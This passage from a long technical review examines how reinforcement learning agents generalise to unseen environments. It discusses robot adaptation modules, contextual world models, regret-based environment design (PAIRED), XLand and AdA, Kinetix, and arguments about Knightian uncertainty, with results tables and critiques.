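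In the second phase, the robot walks using the module's own estimates, which are bad at first. The researchers chose this because the module has to work when the robot stumbles, and recordings of perfect walking would contain no stumbles. Once the robot is in use, the parameters of both networks stay fixed and only the estimate changes.

The simulated tests used slightly wider ranges than training. Loads went up to 7 kg instead of 6 kg, and the highest friction coefficient was 6.0 instead of 4.5. The researchers also redrew the parameters at random during an episode, about ten times in a full-length one. By the formal definition, this makes them part of the state rather than the context, and the robot has to keep updating its estimate. The success rates were as follows:

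| Controller | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Domain randomisation, with no estimate | 62.4% |
| Estimates the 17 physical numbers themselves | 56.5% |
| Adjusts to each setting using 40,000 samples from it | 41.7% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation, with the adaptation module switched off | 52.1% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 73.5% |
| Receives the true eight numbers from the simulator | 76.2% |

The adaptation module recovered most of the benefit of knowing the true context, but estimating the physical parameters directly did worse than making no estimate at all. Kumar and colleagues explain that different combinations of parameters can have the same effect on the robot. The readings may therefore not be enough to identify which combination is present, but the policy only needs enough information to adjust its behaviour.

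The physical robot went well beyond its simulated training in some respects. It carried loads of up to 12 kg. It also walked through sand and mud without falling and got down the stairs on a hiking trail in 70% of attempts, although the simulator had no sinking ground or staircases. The trials were small, with five attempts for each indoor test. The robot had no camera, and it sometimes fell after a sudden drop on the stairs or when rocks blocked several legs.

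This record is harder to interpret than the simulated one. Kumar and colleagues write that the range of training situations should cover what the robot will meet. Their simulator included uneven ground, so for a robot without sight, a staircase may have resembled a familiar mixture of height changes and slips. Such success shows that well-chosen varied factors can cover situations the designer never built, but it gives little indication of which other situations are covered.

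*Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) extends the method to Cassie, a life-sized two-legged robot. In the original method, the walking policy learns with perfect information but then has to work with estimates. The Cassie version adds a third phase, in which the policy trains further using the module's imperfect estimates. The robot walked on foam and slippery surfaces and towed a load, again without real-world training.

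*Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad, 2024) examines what such an estimate should contain. Many methods train the estimating network to predict the next state, freeze it, and only then train the policy. Ndir and colleagues argue that this suits agents that explore a new environment over several episodes, because those agents need to know how the whole environment works. A zero-shot agent gets one attempt with a fixed policy, so it needs only the information that this policy can use. They therefore train the estimator and the policy together, so that the estimator also learns from the policy's errors.

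Their figures for four simulated tasks measure total reward over the course of training, so they show how well the agents learned in the training contexts rather than how well they generalised. Joint training gave the highest total in two tasks. In MountainCar, where a car must climb a slope and the contexts change its engine power, the total was about 511,000 with joint training, 104,000 with a separate estimator, and under 2,000 with no information about the context. Some contexts have negative power, which reverses the controls, so no fixed rule works well for an agent that can't tell which case it is in. In CartPole, the agent without context information did best by a small margin. Estimating the context is valuable when different contexts call for different actions, but otherwise it only gives the agent more to learn.

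### Learned simulators that use the context

Recent work has also built context into *world models*, which are simulators that an agent learns from its own experience. Dreamer, the agent in the pole-balancing experiment, learns to predict its future observations and rewards, then practises in imagined episodes. Prasanna and colleagues gave Dreamer the true context in two ways. The simpler method adds the context to each observation. Their own method, the contextual world model, feeds it into both the policy and the parts of the simulator that predict what happens next.

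They varied gravity and pole length in CartPole, and gravity and the strength of the motors in Walker, where a two-legged figure learns to walk. Training gravity ran from 4.9 to 14.7, around the Earth's 9.8, and test gravity from 0.98 to 19.6. Motor strength ran from 0.5 to 1.5 in training and from 0.1 to 2.0 in testing. The agents received either numerical readings or images. On test values entirely outside the trained ranges, the scores were:

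| Agent | CartPole, pole length varied, readings | CartPole, pole length varied, images | Walker, both factors varied, readings | Walker, both factors varied, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation, context hidden | 0.996 | 0.169 | 0.764 | 0.666 |
| Context added to observations | 0.987 | 0.210 | 0.727 | 0.724 |
| Contextual world model | 1.000 | 0.374 | 0.677 | 0.691 |

The contextual world model had the best average over all tasks, but it did not lead in every setting. In Walker with numerical readings, the agent that was never told the context did best outside the trained ranges. In CartPole, poles of unfamiliar length were trivial for an agent with numerical readings and very hard for one with images. Even an agent trained on a single pole length scored 0.995 on them when it received readings, so the physics of a longer pole was evidently not the obstacle. The world model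 had trouble reconstructing images of longer poles, and its reconstructions were only a few pixels longer than the longest pole in its training data.

A robot usually doesn't know the true context. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025) add a network to Dreamer that estimates the context from a short stretch of recent observations and actions. The network is trained to help predict the next observation, which Ndir and colleagues criticise as a training method for agents that learn without a world model. Röder, Benad and colleagues also prove that a short stretch is enough to identify the context, assuming that small changes in context cause small changes in behaviour and that observations far apart in time are nearly independent.

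They tested the method on Ball-in-Cup, where the agent swings a ball on a string into a cup. Gravity varied over the same ranges as before, and string length ran from 0.15 to 0.45 in training and from 0.03 to 0.6 in testing. Inside the trained ranges, every method scored between 0.92 and 0.95. Outside them, the new method scored 0.37 with numerical readings and 0.27 with images, against about 0.20 and 0.14 for domain randomisation. These are gains of 88% and 96%, but the best score is still little more than a third of what an agent trained for those conditions would achieve. When only one of the two factors left its trained range, the method scored 0.68 with numerical readings.

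The tests were severe. By the standard pendulum formula, a small free swing on the default string takes about 1.6 seconds at the weakest gravity used in training and about 3.5 seconds at the weakest used in testing. An agent that has learned to time its movements to the faster swings will badly mistime them when the swings are slower.

In Walker, the method scored 0.78 with readings, only 4% better than domain randomisation. Röder and colleagues suggest that the Walker tests were less extreme. They also found that agents in Ball-in-Cup extrapolated better with the estimated context than with the true one, perhaps because agents given the exact values overfit to them. In Walker with images, however, an agent that knew the true context did slightly better.

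They also checked whether the estimate had physical meaning. Changing one of its eight numbers made the imagined ball swing as if the string were shorter and gravity stronger. The network had therefore learned something about the mechanics of the task, but had merged two factors into one number. That may be enough within the trained ranges, where the agent only has to know how the ball will swing.

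### Outside the trained range

These results partly support Kirk and colleagues' warning that standard methods are unlikely to extrapolate. The warning is too strong if taken literally, since agents without any special method handled unfamiliar poles almost perfectly when they had numerical readings. It holds better where the right behaviour changes a lot, as in Ball-in-Cup.

Prior knowledge, one of the suggested remedies, helped in two of the reviewed studies, where agents that processed instructions with a pretrained language model were better at following new instructions. A strong built-in assumption, or *inductive bias*, can also help. For example, a network designed to reason about relations between objects can perform better when there are more objects than it saw in training. Among the experiments described here, the robot results give adaptation during the episode the strongest practical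 support.

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends that researchers report scores on several test sets, each for a different kind of variation, instead of a single number. It also recommends testing how many training contexts a method needs, since new real-world contexts may be expensive to obtain. It calls for more work on changes in dynamics, and on agents that learn only from recorded data and then face new environments. One proposed test would train an agent on recordings from 200 Procgen levels and score it on the full distribution of levels.

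Kirk and colleagues also describe reality as "dynamic, open-ended and always changing", and they expect future systems to work in environments that keep changing after deployment. They recommend continual reinforcement learning as the most sensible way to relax the zero-shot restriction, and call for new benchmarks that would serve both fields.

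## The case for very broad training

The methods described so far need a designer who can say what will vary, which some researchers regard as their weak point. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) argues that listing every edge case of a real application may be impossible, and that even with such a list, designing a sensible range of training environments would take a lot of work. Dennis and colleagues would rather have a program build the environments.

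A more ambitious view is that an agent with a large network and a long memory, trained on a wide enough range of environments, should pick up general habits such as exploring, trying things out and noticing whether they worked. Those habits should then carry over to tasks that nobody foresaw.

### Letting a program design the environments

In *unsupervised environment design*, the developer supplies an environment with some free parameters, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and a method chooses their values during training. The simplest version, domain randomisation, chooses them at random, regardless of what the agent can already do. Randomly scattered blocks almost never form corridors, so an agent trained this way rarely meets anything like a maze. At the opposite extreme, a generator that learns to make the agent fail soon walls off the goal completely, and the agent learns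 nothing because the task is impossible.

Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, aims between the two by using *regret*, the difference between the best return available in an environment and the return that the agent actually earned. Nobody knows the best available return, so PAIRED estimates it with a second agent. A round of training goes as follows:

1. The generator places the starting point, the goal and then the walls, one at a time.
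2. Two agents each make several attempts at the finished maze. The *protagonist* is the agent that the developer wants to train, and the *antagonist* is there for comparison.
3. The program subtracts the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best return. The result is the estimated regret.
4. All three learn from it. The generator and the antagonist receive the regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

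In Dennis and colleagues' mazes, an agent that reaches the goal at step M, out of a maximum of T, earns 1 − 0.9 × M/T, and an agent that never reaches it earns 0. Suppose T is 250 and each agent makes four attempts. The antagonist's best attempt takes 50 steps, which earns 0.82. The protagonist reaches the goal once, in 100 steps, which earns 0.64, and fails three times, so it averages 0.16. The regret is 0.66, and the generator learns to build more mazes of this sort. If the protagonist later learns to reach the goal in 75 steps on every attempt, it earns 0.73 and the regret drops to 0.09. The generator then has to find other mazes that the protagonist can't solve.

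Applying the same formula to four invented mazes shows what the generator gains from each:

| Maze | Antagonist's best return | Protagonist's average return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open floor, both agents need 10 steps | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Short detour, as above | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| Long winding route, 150 steps for the antagonist, too hard for the protagonist | 0.46 | 0 | 0.46 |

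A generator rewarded only for the protagonist's failures would score as well with the walled-off goal as with the winding route. With regret as its reward, it gets nothing for the walled-off goal. It gets less for the winding route than for the detour because even the antagonist scores lower on a long route. The generator therefore tends to propose the easiest mazes that the protagonist can't yet solve, and the mazes get harder as the protagonist improves.

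### What the equilibrium guarantees

Dennis and colleagues prove a result about the point where this game settles. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. Suppose that training reaches one, and that the generator and the antagonist couldn't gain even by changing together. Then the protagonist's policy π_P is one that minimises

max over π_A and θ of [ U(π_A, θ) − U(π_P, θ) ],

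where θ is a setting of the free parameters and U is the return. The protagonist's largest shortfall, measured against the best policy for each setting, is then as small as any policy can make it.

An example from Dennis and colleagues shows how minimising the largest regret differs from maximising average return. One policy earns 75 in each of five environments. Five other policies each earn 100 in four environments and 0 in the fifth, and each fails in a different environment. These five average 80, so an agent that maximises average return will learn one of them and fail somewhere. The first policy's largest regret, its shortfall from the best policy in any environment, is only 25, compared with 100 for each of the others. Dennis and colleagues also prove that if the gap between success and failure is larger than the differences within either class, and some policy succeeds wherever success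 is possible, then minimising the largest regret produces a policy that does so too.

Real training may not meet the conditions for this guarantee. Dennis and colleagues note that learning with several agents does not always converge. If the generator and the antagonist fail to coordinate, the proof shows only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every setting, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly. As with worst-case training, the guarantee also covers only the variation the developer included, here through the free parameters.

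The generator could place up to 50 blocks in a room of 13 by 13 cells, and the agents saw only a small patch around themselves. The researchers tested the protagonist on human-designed layouts. It solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of trials and one called Maze in 18%. Agents trained against a purely hostile generator managed 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random layouts solved neither. The protagonist's advantage is clear, but its success rates are low, and the researchers picked their training settings partly by testing on a different maze and a different labyrinth. The test layouts were also unlikely arrangements of familiar blocks, with no new objects or rules.

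A second experiment tested changes that the generator could not make. The agent was a simulated hopping robot, and during training the generator could only apply extra forces to its joints. The researchers then tested it with altered mass and friction, and it performed better than a robot trained against an adversarial generator. This is a modest step beyond the training conditions, since extra force on a joint can have much the same effect as a heavier limb.

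### Environments and agents that develop together

PAIRED uses its generator to produce one good policy. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier algorithm that instead keeps a collection of environments, along with agents that learn to solve them. The environments are two-dimensional obstacle courses for a two-legged walker, and the algorithm can change the type and difficulty of the obstacles. The solution to one course can serve as a stepping stone to a harder one. *Enhanced POET* (2020) describes the goal as an ever-expanding tree of challenges and solutions, and compares it with evolution, in which both giraffes and caterpillars came to solve the challenge posed by the leaves of trees.

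The two methods also control difficulty differently. According to Dennis and colleagues, POET generates many courses, tests all its agents on each one, and discards courses using reward thresholds that the researchers set by hand. PAIRED sets difficulty by comparing the two agents. Dennis and colleagues also note that the POET studies didn't test whether the agents do better in new environments. POET is therefore evidence that a program can keep producing and solving harder problems, but it provides little evidence about whether its agents are ready for problems from elsewhere.

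### XLand

DeepMind's *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Open-Ended Learning Team, Stooke and colleagues, 2021) tested the idea on a much larger scale. Its agents play in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world with ramps, raised floors and movable objects. A task combines a layout, a goal for each player, and the other players' policies. Goals consist of simple relations such as "near", "on", "see" and "hold", joined by "and", "or" and "not". For example, a player might have to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. With about 200 such relations, there are more than 10^37 two-player games, and a world of nine by nine tiles has more than 10^16 possible layouts.

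The generator kept the controls, the physics, the set of building tiles and the vocabulary of goals fixed, and could vary everything else. A task entered training only if random play scored badly on it and the agent rarely scored well but reliably beat random play. Each episode lasted 900 steps, and the agent earned one point for every step on which its goal was met. It could see its goal but not its reward.

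The final agent earned some reward in 95% of the held-out tasks from the generator. The researchers examined the rest and found that people couldn't solve them either. "Some reward" can mean a single step out of 900, so this measures how rarely the agent failed completely. A more demanding test used 42 tasks the researchers made by hand, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag, neither of which the agent had played in training. The agent averaged 585 points on these tasks, at least 65% of the best possible score.

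Some hand-made tasks used layouts that the generator could not produce. In one, the target was on a raised floor with no ramp, whereas the floors in every training world were connected. The agent threw objects about until a slab came to rest against the ledge, then froze the slab in place with a gadget and climbed up. The researchers acknowledge that this may have been a general habit of moving objects around when stuck, rather than a plan. That would support broad training nearly as well, because such a habit can solve a problem that the agent has never met.

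The agent failed other tasks of this type. When a chasm separated it from its target, it fell in and could not get out. No training world had a pit without an exit, so it had never needed to be careful around one. It also failed when it had to build several ramps or lure another player onto a particular floor. After 30 more minutes of training on an easy version of the luring task, it succeeded consistently, but zero-shot tests don't allow extra training.

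The researchers also changed the agent's goal partway through an episode, which never happened in training. Its score was almost the same as when it started an episode with the new goal. The goals used the same vocabulary as in training, so only the mid-episode change was new.

### Agents that experiment with unfamiliar rules

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023), the successor project, added "production rules" to XLand, so tasks varied in their rules as well as their layouts and goals. One such rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube whenever the two come close together. The designers could hide all or part of a rule, so the agent had to discover it by experiment. They estimated that there were over 10^40 possible tasks.

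Their agent, AdA, gets several trials of 10 to 40 seconds at each task. Its memory carries over between trials, but its network parameters don't change. Performance on the first trial measures zero-shot generalisation, and improvement over later trials measures adaptation. Because AdA also observes its reward, the later trials are a more lenient test than Kirk and colleagues' zero-shot setting.

Given more trials, AdA improved on over 80% of 1,000 unseen tasks from the generator. The team also tested both AdA and people on 30 handmade single-player tasks. AdA's median score rose with practice about as steeply as the human players' score, or more steeply. Their absolute scores are harder to compare because the human players reported lag. AdA solved a few tasks that people could not, probably because those tasks needed precise control. People solved a few that AdA could not, including one that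 required using one object as a tool to move another, which hardly ever happens in XLand.

The team also trained the same networks on pools of 200 million and 25 billion tasks. Training on the larger pool led to higher scores on unseen tasks, and the gain was greater for the larger network. Scores also rose steadily as the team enlarged the main part of the network from 6 million to 265 million parameters and lengthened its memory. The improvements were greatest on the tasks where the agents did worst. Enlarging the network improved adaptation over several trials more than it improved the first attempt. A plain recurrent network of the same total size did not adapt at all, so memory design mattered as much as scale.

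### Kinetix

*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) applies the same reasoning to physics puzzles. It generates tens of millions of two-dimensional scenes from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. In every scene, the agent has to make a green shape touch a blue one without the green shape touching anything red. It controls all the motors and thrusters, so its body may be a walker in one scene and a grasping arm in the next. The goal, the physics and the four types of component stay the same.

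Most random scenes are trivial or impossible, so the researchers measure the agent's success rate p on each scene and train on those where p(1 − p) is high. A scene that the agent solves half the time scores 0.25, one that it solves nine times out of ten scores 0.09, and one that it always or never solves scores 0. Like regret, this score filters out both impossible and mastered tasks. In preliminary Kinetix experiments, a method that estimates regret did no better than training on random scenes, although it had worked well for AdA. The best way to choose tasks evidently depends on the environment.

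After 5 billion steps of training, Matthews and colleagues tested the agents on 74 hand-designed levels, some modelled on well-known benchmarks such as pole balancing. The agents solved most of the small levels at the first attempt and some of the medium ones, but progress on the large levels was slow and uneven. The researchers state that the hand-designed levels are within the range of scenes that their generator can produce. The results therefore show that training on random scenes prepares an agent for meaningful ones, which is useful because random scenes take almost no effort to make. The tests did not include a new kind of physics or goal.

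### Why breadth might extend further

The argument for extrapolating from these results is that an agent facing billions of tasks can't memorise a solution to each, so the most useful thing to learn is a way of finding solutions. The XLand researchers describe behaviour of this kind, such as experimenting until the goal appears to be met. Their agents also kept getting better at hide and seek as training went on, although it was not among the training games. The researchers suppose that the skill came from other tasks.

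If scores rise regularly with the size of the network, the memory and the pool of tasks, there is no obvious reason for them to stop rising at the sizes researchers have tried. The Adaptive Agents Team suggest on this basis that such models may become the standard starting point for useful real-world control problems. They claim that a future model would learn to solve those problems quickly after some trials or further training, which is weaker than claiming that it would do well on the first attempt.

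The main weakness of this evidence is that the team measured the effect of scale on test tasks drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks. Larger agents and larger task pools led to better results on more tasks from that generator, but extending this to tasks from elsewhere requires an extra assumption. The hand-made tasks test that assumption most directly, and the results are mixed. XLand's agent got past the missing ramp but not the chasm, and AdA struggled to use one object as a tool on another. AdA could also learn from watching a demonstration, but the team report that demonstrations by people could not overcome the limits of its training tasks.

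### The objection from shared rules

Critics can add that even the hand-made tasks in XLand share their physics, actions and goal vocabulary with every training task, and that the gadgets work the same way. The huge task counts don't answer this objection, because the number of arrangements a generator allows can grow enormously without adding any new factor of variation. A lock with 40 dials of ten digits, for example, has 10^40 combinations, but someone who has opened one such lock knows what kind of problem the next one will be.

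The production rules weaken this objection, because they change how the world works from one task to the next, and AdA had to discover rules it had never encountered. But all the rules take the same form, in which certain objects meet and are replaced by others. An agent could learn to expect rules of that form and still fail in a world where objects wear out, or where pressing "forward" stops working after a while.

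A stronger reply is that variety need not come only from a hand-built generator. Matthews and colleagues describe the view that large networks trained on vast amounts of text and video will eventually produce a general agent. Human records cover ice, fire, machinery and breakdowns without a designer having to list them as parameters, so pretraining on these records offers a much wider range than XLand or Kinetix can. Two studies in Kirk and colleagues' survey found that such pretraining already helps with new instructions. The SIMA Team (2025) presents *SIMA 2* as a generalist agent that acts in virtual worlds.

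Matthews and colleagues doubt that recorded data is enough, because agents trained on fixed datasets are often limited to the abilities found in the data. They prefer agents that gather their own experience. The two approaches could be combined, with agents learning about the world from human data and practising in simulation. For example, a robot could learn from text to slow down on ice, and learn in simulation how to place its feet.

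Pretraining also makes it harder to tell whether an agent has generalised. The XLand researchers could be certain that every training world had a ramp to a raised floor, because they had written the generator. A developer who trains on a large part of the internet can seldom be so sure that the data didn't include a test task or something very close to it. Success might reflect wide coverage rather than an ability to handle unfamiliar situations. If the only aim is an agent that works, coverage may be enough, provided that people have already recorded the situations it meets.

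## The case that agents must be prepared for an unknown future

Broad training helps as long as the situations an agent meets resemble ones that people have already recorded or simulated. In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent in the open world cannot count on this. Power cuts, market crashes and new fashions arise from interactions among billions of people, and nobody can foresee them all. Lehman and colleagues therefore want agents to have a general ability to handle situations their designers did not anticipate. They consider this ability a pillar of general intelligence that machine learning has largely overlooked.

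They call an agent robust in this sense if it can "succeed or at least fail gracefully" in situations nobody could have foreseen. A delivery robot that meets its first flooded street fails gracefully if it stops and calls for help, but not if it drives into the water. A benchmark that counted only deliveries would score both outcomes as zero.

### Risk and uncertainty

The argument rests on the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, which people can measure with probabilities, and uncertainty, which they can't. An insurer faces risk because it doesn't know which houses will burn down this year but can estimate the number from past records. Uncertainty in Knight's sense is now called *Knightian uncertainty*, or more loosely "unknown unknowns".

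Lehman and colleagues borrow an example from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. Before the wheel existed, nobody could have stated the probability of its invention, because anyone who could describe the event would already have had the idea of a wheel. Lehman and colleagues add their own example of a cave dweller trying to estimate the year when people will invent graphics processors.

On this view, most robustness training deals only with risk, because the designer has to list the possible conditions beforehand, even if the method doesn't need their probabilities. Lehman and colleagues find the same weakness in nearly all extensions of the Markov decision process, because a researcher has to quantify future changes whose nature is unknown. They doubt that adding noise to a simulator prepares an agent for a new type of actor in its world.

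Lehman and colleagues also argue that training hard against an incomplete list can leave an agent worse prepared for everything else. For example, an aircraft that carries only enough fuel to reach its destination is slightly cheaper to run on a normal flight. Spare fuel helps in many emergencies, including ones nobody has thought of, but an optimiser scored only on normal flights would remove it. They see the subprime mortgage crisis of 2007 as partly a failure of this kind, because financiers assumed that large numbers of high-risk loans would not default together.

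Copies of one policy can fail together. If hundreds of self-driving cars run the same policy and meet the same rare weather, they may all crash on the same day, even though training treated each failure as a separate event.

Lehman and colleagues don't measure how much fragility such training adds. It may not always add any, since Kumar and colleagues found that policies trained across many settings tend to be too cautious, which is the opposite fault.

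### The mushroom example

Lehman and colleagues use an example to challenge some researchers' hope that neural networks will generalise well enough to cope with the unforeseen. An agent decides whether to eat mushrooms based on the size and thickness of their caps, and its network learns a boundary between the edible and deadly species in its training data. When the agent meets a species that nobody has seen before, the network will still place it on one side of the boundary, and the agent will eat it if that is the edible side. Lehman and colleagues think it would be more rational to leave the mushroom alone, because it is new and a mistake would be fatal.

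The problem comes from training, which rewards the network for classifying known mushrooms correctly, on the assumption that future mushrooms will come from the same population. Nothing in training teaches the network to treat unfamiliarity as a warning.

Lehman and colleagues welcome research on detectors for unfamiliar inputs but say that these leave open what the agent should do next. The right response depends on the situation. Someone who refuses an unknown mushroom misses one meal, but a car that brakes hard whenever it detects an unfamiliar object on a motorway could cause the accident that braking was meant to prevent.

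The mushroom is a mild case of Knightian uncertainty, however. The species is new, but the agent knows that a mushroom can be edible or deadly and can choose accordingly. The invention of the wheel is a purer case, because nobody could have listed it among the possible outcomes beforehand.

### Why learning to learn may not be enough

Meta-reinforcement learning looks like a natural answer, since it trains an agent on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to another. Lehman and colleagues argue that the usual set-up rewards something narrower. They offer a sketch, which they call a caricature, of how an ideal agent would behave after such training:

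1. It receives a task from the same collection as its training tasks, and can't tell at first which kind of task it is.
2. It takes the actions that will most efficiently identify the task.
3. It applies a solution that it has already learned from many similar tasks.

In the version of MountainCar where some contexts reverse the controls, an agent can press the pedal, see which way the car moves, and switch to the matching routine. It has adapted, but only by choosing between two routines it had practised. If the engine began to overheat, nothing in its training would have rewarded it for working out a new routine. The researcher still has to specify the collection of tasks, so the range of possible situations is still fixed in advance, though it now covers many tasks instead of one.

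This describes what the training objective rewards, which may differ from what a trained agent can do. For example, AdA improved with practice on XLand tasks it had not been trained on, although their rules all had a familiar form.

Lehman and colleagues make a related complaint about continual learning, that researchers have concentrated on stopping networks from forgetting old skills rather than on preparing them for novel situations. To their knowledge, neither approach has enabled agents to cope with many qualitatively new situations over a long deployment.

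### The verdict on zero-shot generalisation

Lehman and colleagues briefly discuss zero-shot generalisation, which they consider very relevant because performing well immediately in unfamiliar environments is similar to being robust to Knightian uncertainty. To their knowledge, however, current methods do not give robustness to "qualitatively new challenges or degrees of variation". They add that the formalism leaves out the process through which new situations emerge over time, which they consider central to how real agents cope. They still call the area exciting and say that it may help.

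Lehman and colleagues base their claim about current methods on a reading of the literature and ran no experiment. The passage cites only the survey by Kirk and colleagues and a 2017 paper on one method. A single clear counterexample would refute the claim, but whether one exists depends on what counts as "qualitatively new". The robot that Kumar and colleagues tested on the stairs of a hiking trail is a borderline case.

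Lehman and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as "time-blind" for four reasons, among them its fixed training distribution and its separate episodes. The claim that the formalism leaves out change over time follows from the definition of a contextual MDP and needs no experiment. That doesn't show that agents trained under it will fail.

### Two strategies

Lehman and colleagues contrast two ways of preparing agents for an open world. Under *anticipate-and-train*, developers collect varied problems, add others they think might arise, train one policy on them until it stops improving, and deploy it. Domain randomisation works this way, as does much of the development of large language models, including the practice of searching for a model's failures and training them away. Developers hope the policy will generalise to whatever they missed.

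Under *diversify-and-filter*, many different solutions exist at once, new ones keep appearing, and unforeseen events eliminate those that can't cope. Lehman and colleagues see evolution, market competition and science as examples. Nobody has to predict the next problem, as long as some of the existing solutions can survive it.

Biological evolution is their main evidence that this can work. In the late 1980s, zebra mussels travelled from Europe to the North American Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks, where they outcompeted native species and clogged water intake pipes. They were thriving in a place for which their ancestors' evolution had not prepared them. Lehman and colleagues attribute this kind of robustness to four features of evolution that reinforce one another:

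1. **Persistence is the test, with no time limit.** A way of life can succeed for ages and still fail. Trilobites lasted for over 200 million years before better-adapted animals, such as early jawed fish, drove them into decline.
2. **Life keeps diversifying.** Lehman and colleagues describe each lineage as a bet on how to survive into the future, and new bets constantly replace failed ones.
3. **Organisms create new situations for one another.** High branches gave giraffes a new source of food, and a faster predator is a new danger to its prey.
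4. **Almost anything about an organism can change.** This includes its brain and the way it learns, whereas researchers usually fix an artificial agent's network design and learning algorithm in advance.

Evolution can produce simple rules that apply to many situations. Toads try to eat small moving things and avoid large ones, and mice have a general fear of open spaces. The toad's rule would lead it to avoid a lawnmower, although lawnmowers played no part in the rule's evolution.

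Lehman and colleagues suggest that a developer could imitate the process by training many different policies that all solve the ordinary training environments, then discarding those that fail on unusual test cases written by people or by a language model. This would add diversity and filtering, but somebody or something would still have to think of the test cases. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge a version of this difficulty when they say that training on imagined scenarios still amounts to anticipate-and-train.

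A richer imitation would need a simulated world whose inhabitants keep creating surprises for one another. Researchers in artificial life have tried to build such worlds, but Lehman and colleagues say that nobody knows how to keep the process going for long or has yet studied whether it produces robustness to the unknown. The case for diversify-and-filter therefore rests on examples from nature and human institutions, not on demonstrations in artificial agents.

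### Others who argue similarly

Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024), in *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*, argue that games will remain useful for research on general intelligence only if the rules can change without warning. In their main example, an agent is playing chess when the rook suddenly starts to move like a bishop or a king. They define a game of Knightian uncertainty as one whose transitions, rewards, actions and observations can all change abruptly at any point. The agent doesn't know which game it is playing, or even which games are possible.

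Samothrakis and colleagues propose a two-stage test. An agent that has learned standard chess first faces variants, such as games with shuffled starting positions or unfamiliar pieces. They call these "near" cases and say that domain randomisation could reach them. The agent then has to play "far" games, such as poker or backgammon, without a model of the rules. It would see a few demonstrations of the new game, perhaps five to ten, so the test is easier in this respect than a zero-shot test.

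The proposal includes no results for game-playing agents. Its one experiment fits two standard prediction methods to a simple pattern with a region missing from the training data. Their average squared error was about 0.01 on ordinary test points, but 0.42 and 0.29 in the missing region. This shows how poorly standard methods can fill a gap, but it is little evidence of what a large agent would do if the rule for moving a rook changed. A fixed list of far games also works as a test of the unknown only for a limited time, because developers can train on every game once the list is public.

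Hamidi and Deacon (2026) approach the subject from artificial life research. Their paper, *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, responds to a 2024 critique by Abel and colleagues of three basic commitments of reinforcement learning: modelling the environment as an MDP, treating learning as the search for an optimal policy, and defining goals by a single number. Hamidi and Deacon describe evolution as driven by two processes, optimisation, which improves an existing way of life, and an open-ended search for novelty, which produces new ones. They think optimisation suits known unknowns and novelty search suits unknown unknowns, and they explicitly agree with Lehman and colleagues that the MDP excludes Knightian uncertainty.

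Hamidi and Deacon add detail about how novelty arises. Organisms escape competition by moving into new niches, they change the environments of others, and they only have to be good enough to survive. But this account is not independent evidence that agents need diversify-and-filter, because it draws on the same arguments and on earlier work by Lehman and Stanley. Hamidi and Deacon also say that evolution can't fully explain agency, since evolution requires organisms that already maintain and copy themselves.

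### Whether everything can have a probability

Some economists, including Milton Friedman, reject Knight's distinction. Lehman and colleagues quote Friedman's claim that we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event".

The mushroom example fits Friedman's view better than Lehman and colleagues allow. Suppose that a meal gains 1 point and death loses 1,000. Eating an unknown mushroom is worthwhile on average only if the chance that it is deadly is below 1 in 1,001. Someone who believes that 1% of unfamiliar species are deadly will use ordinary probability and refuse it, as Lehman and colleagues recommend. The trained network went wrong because it had no sensible estimate of the risk from unfamiliar species.

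Lehman and colleagues reply that Friedman in effect blames people for failing to anticipate everything, even when the calculation is impossible. They say machine-learning researchers instead blame the experimenter for leaving something out of the training environments. Lehman and colleagues assume that the distinction is meaningful, and argue that some policies hold up better than others even when nobody can state the probabilities, as the aircraft's spare fuel shows.

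Friedman's view is also hard to apply to the design of agents. He was describing behaviour, and an observer can nearly always find probabilities that fit a choice after someone has made it. A designer needs the probabilities beforehand, and can't get them from the claim that people act as if they had them.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) reply directly in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*. A language model gives some probability to every possible sequence of words, including descriptions of things nobody has thought of. They therefore argue that it can represent unknown unknowns as rare events, or as part of the *missing mass*, the total probability of everything that has not yet appeared in the data.

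Statisticians can estimate the missing mass without listing what it contains. If a collector picks 100 mushrooms at random and five of the species turn up exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next mushroom belongs to a new species is about 5 in 100. This answers part of the objection, because it attaches a probability to "something new". But the estimate is valid only if the next mushroom comes from the same forest, and it doesn't show whether the new species is poisonous.

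Lehman and colleagues accept that a network can output a probability for any input, but see no theoretical reason to trust that probability when the input is far from the training data. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues concede that assigning probabilities to factors beyond a model's knowledge remains a problem. They also note that their method requires someone to propose the sources of uncertainty in advance.

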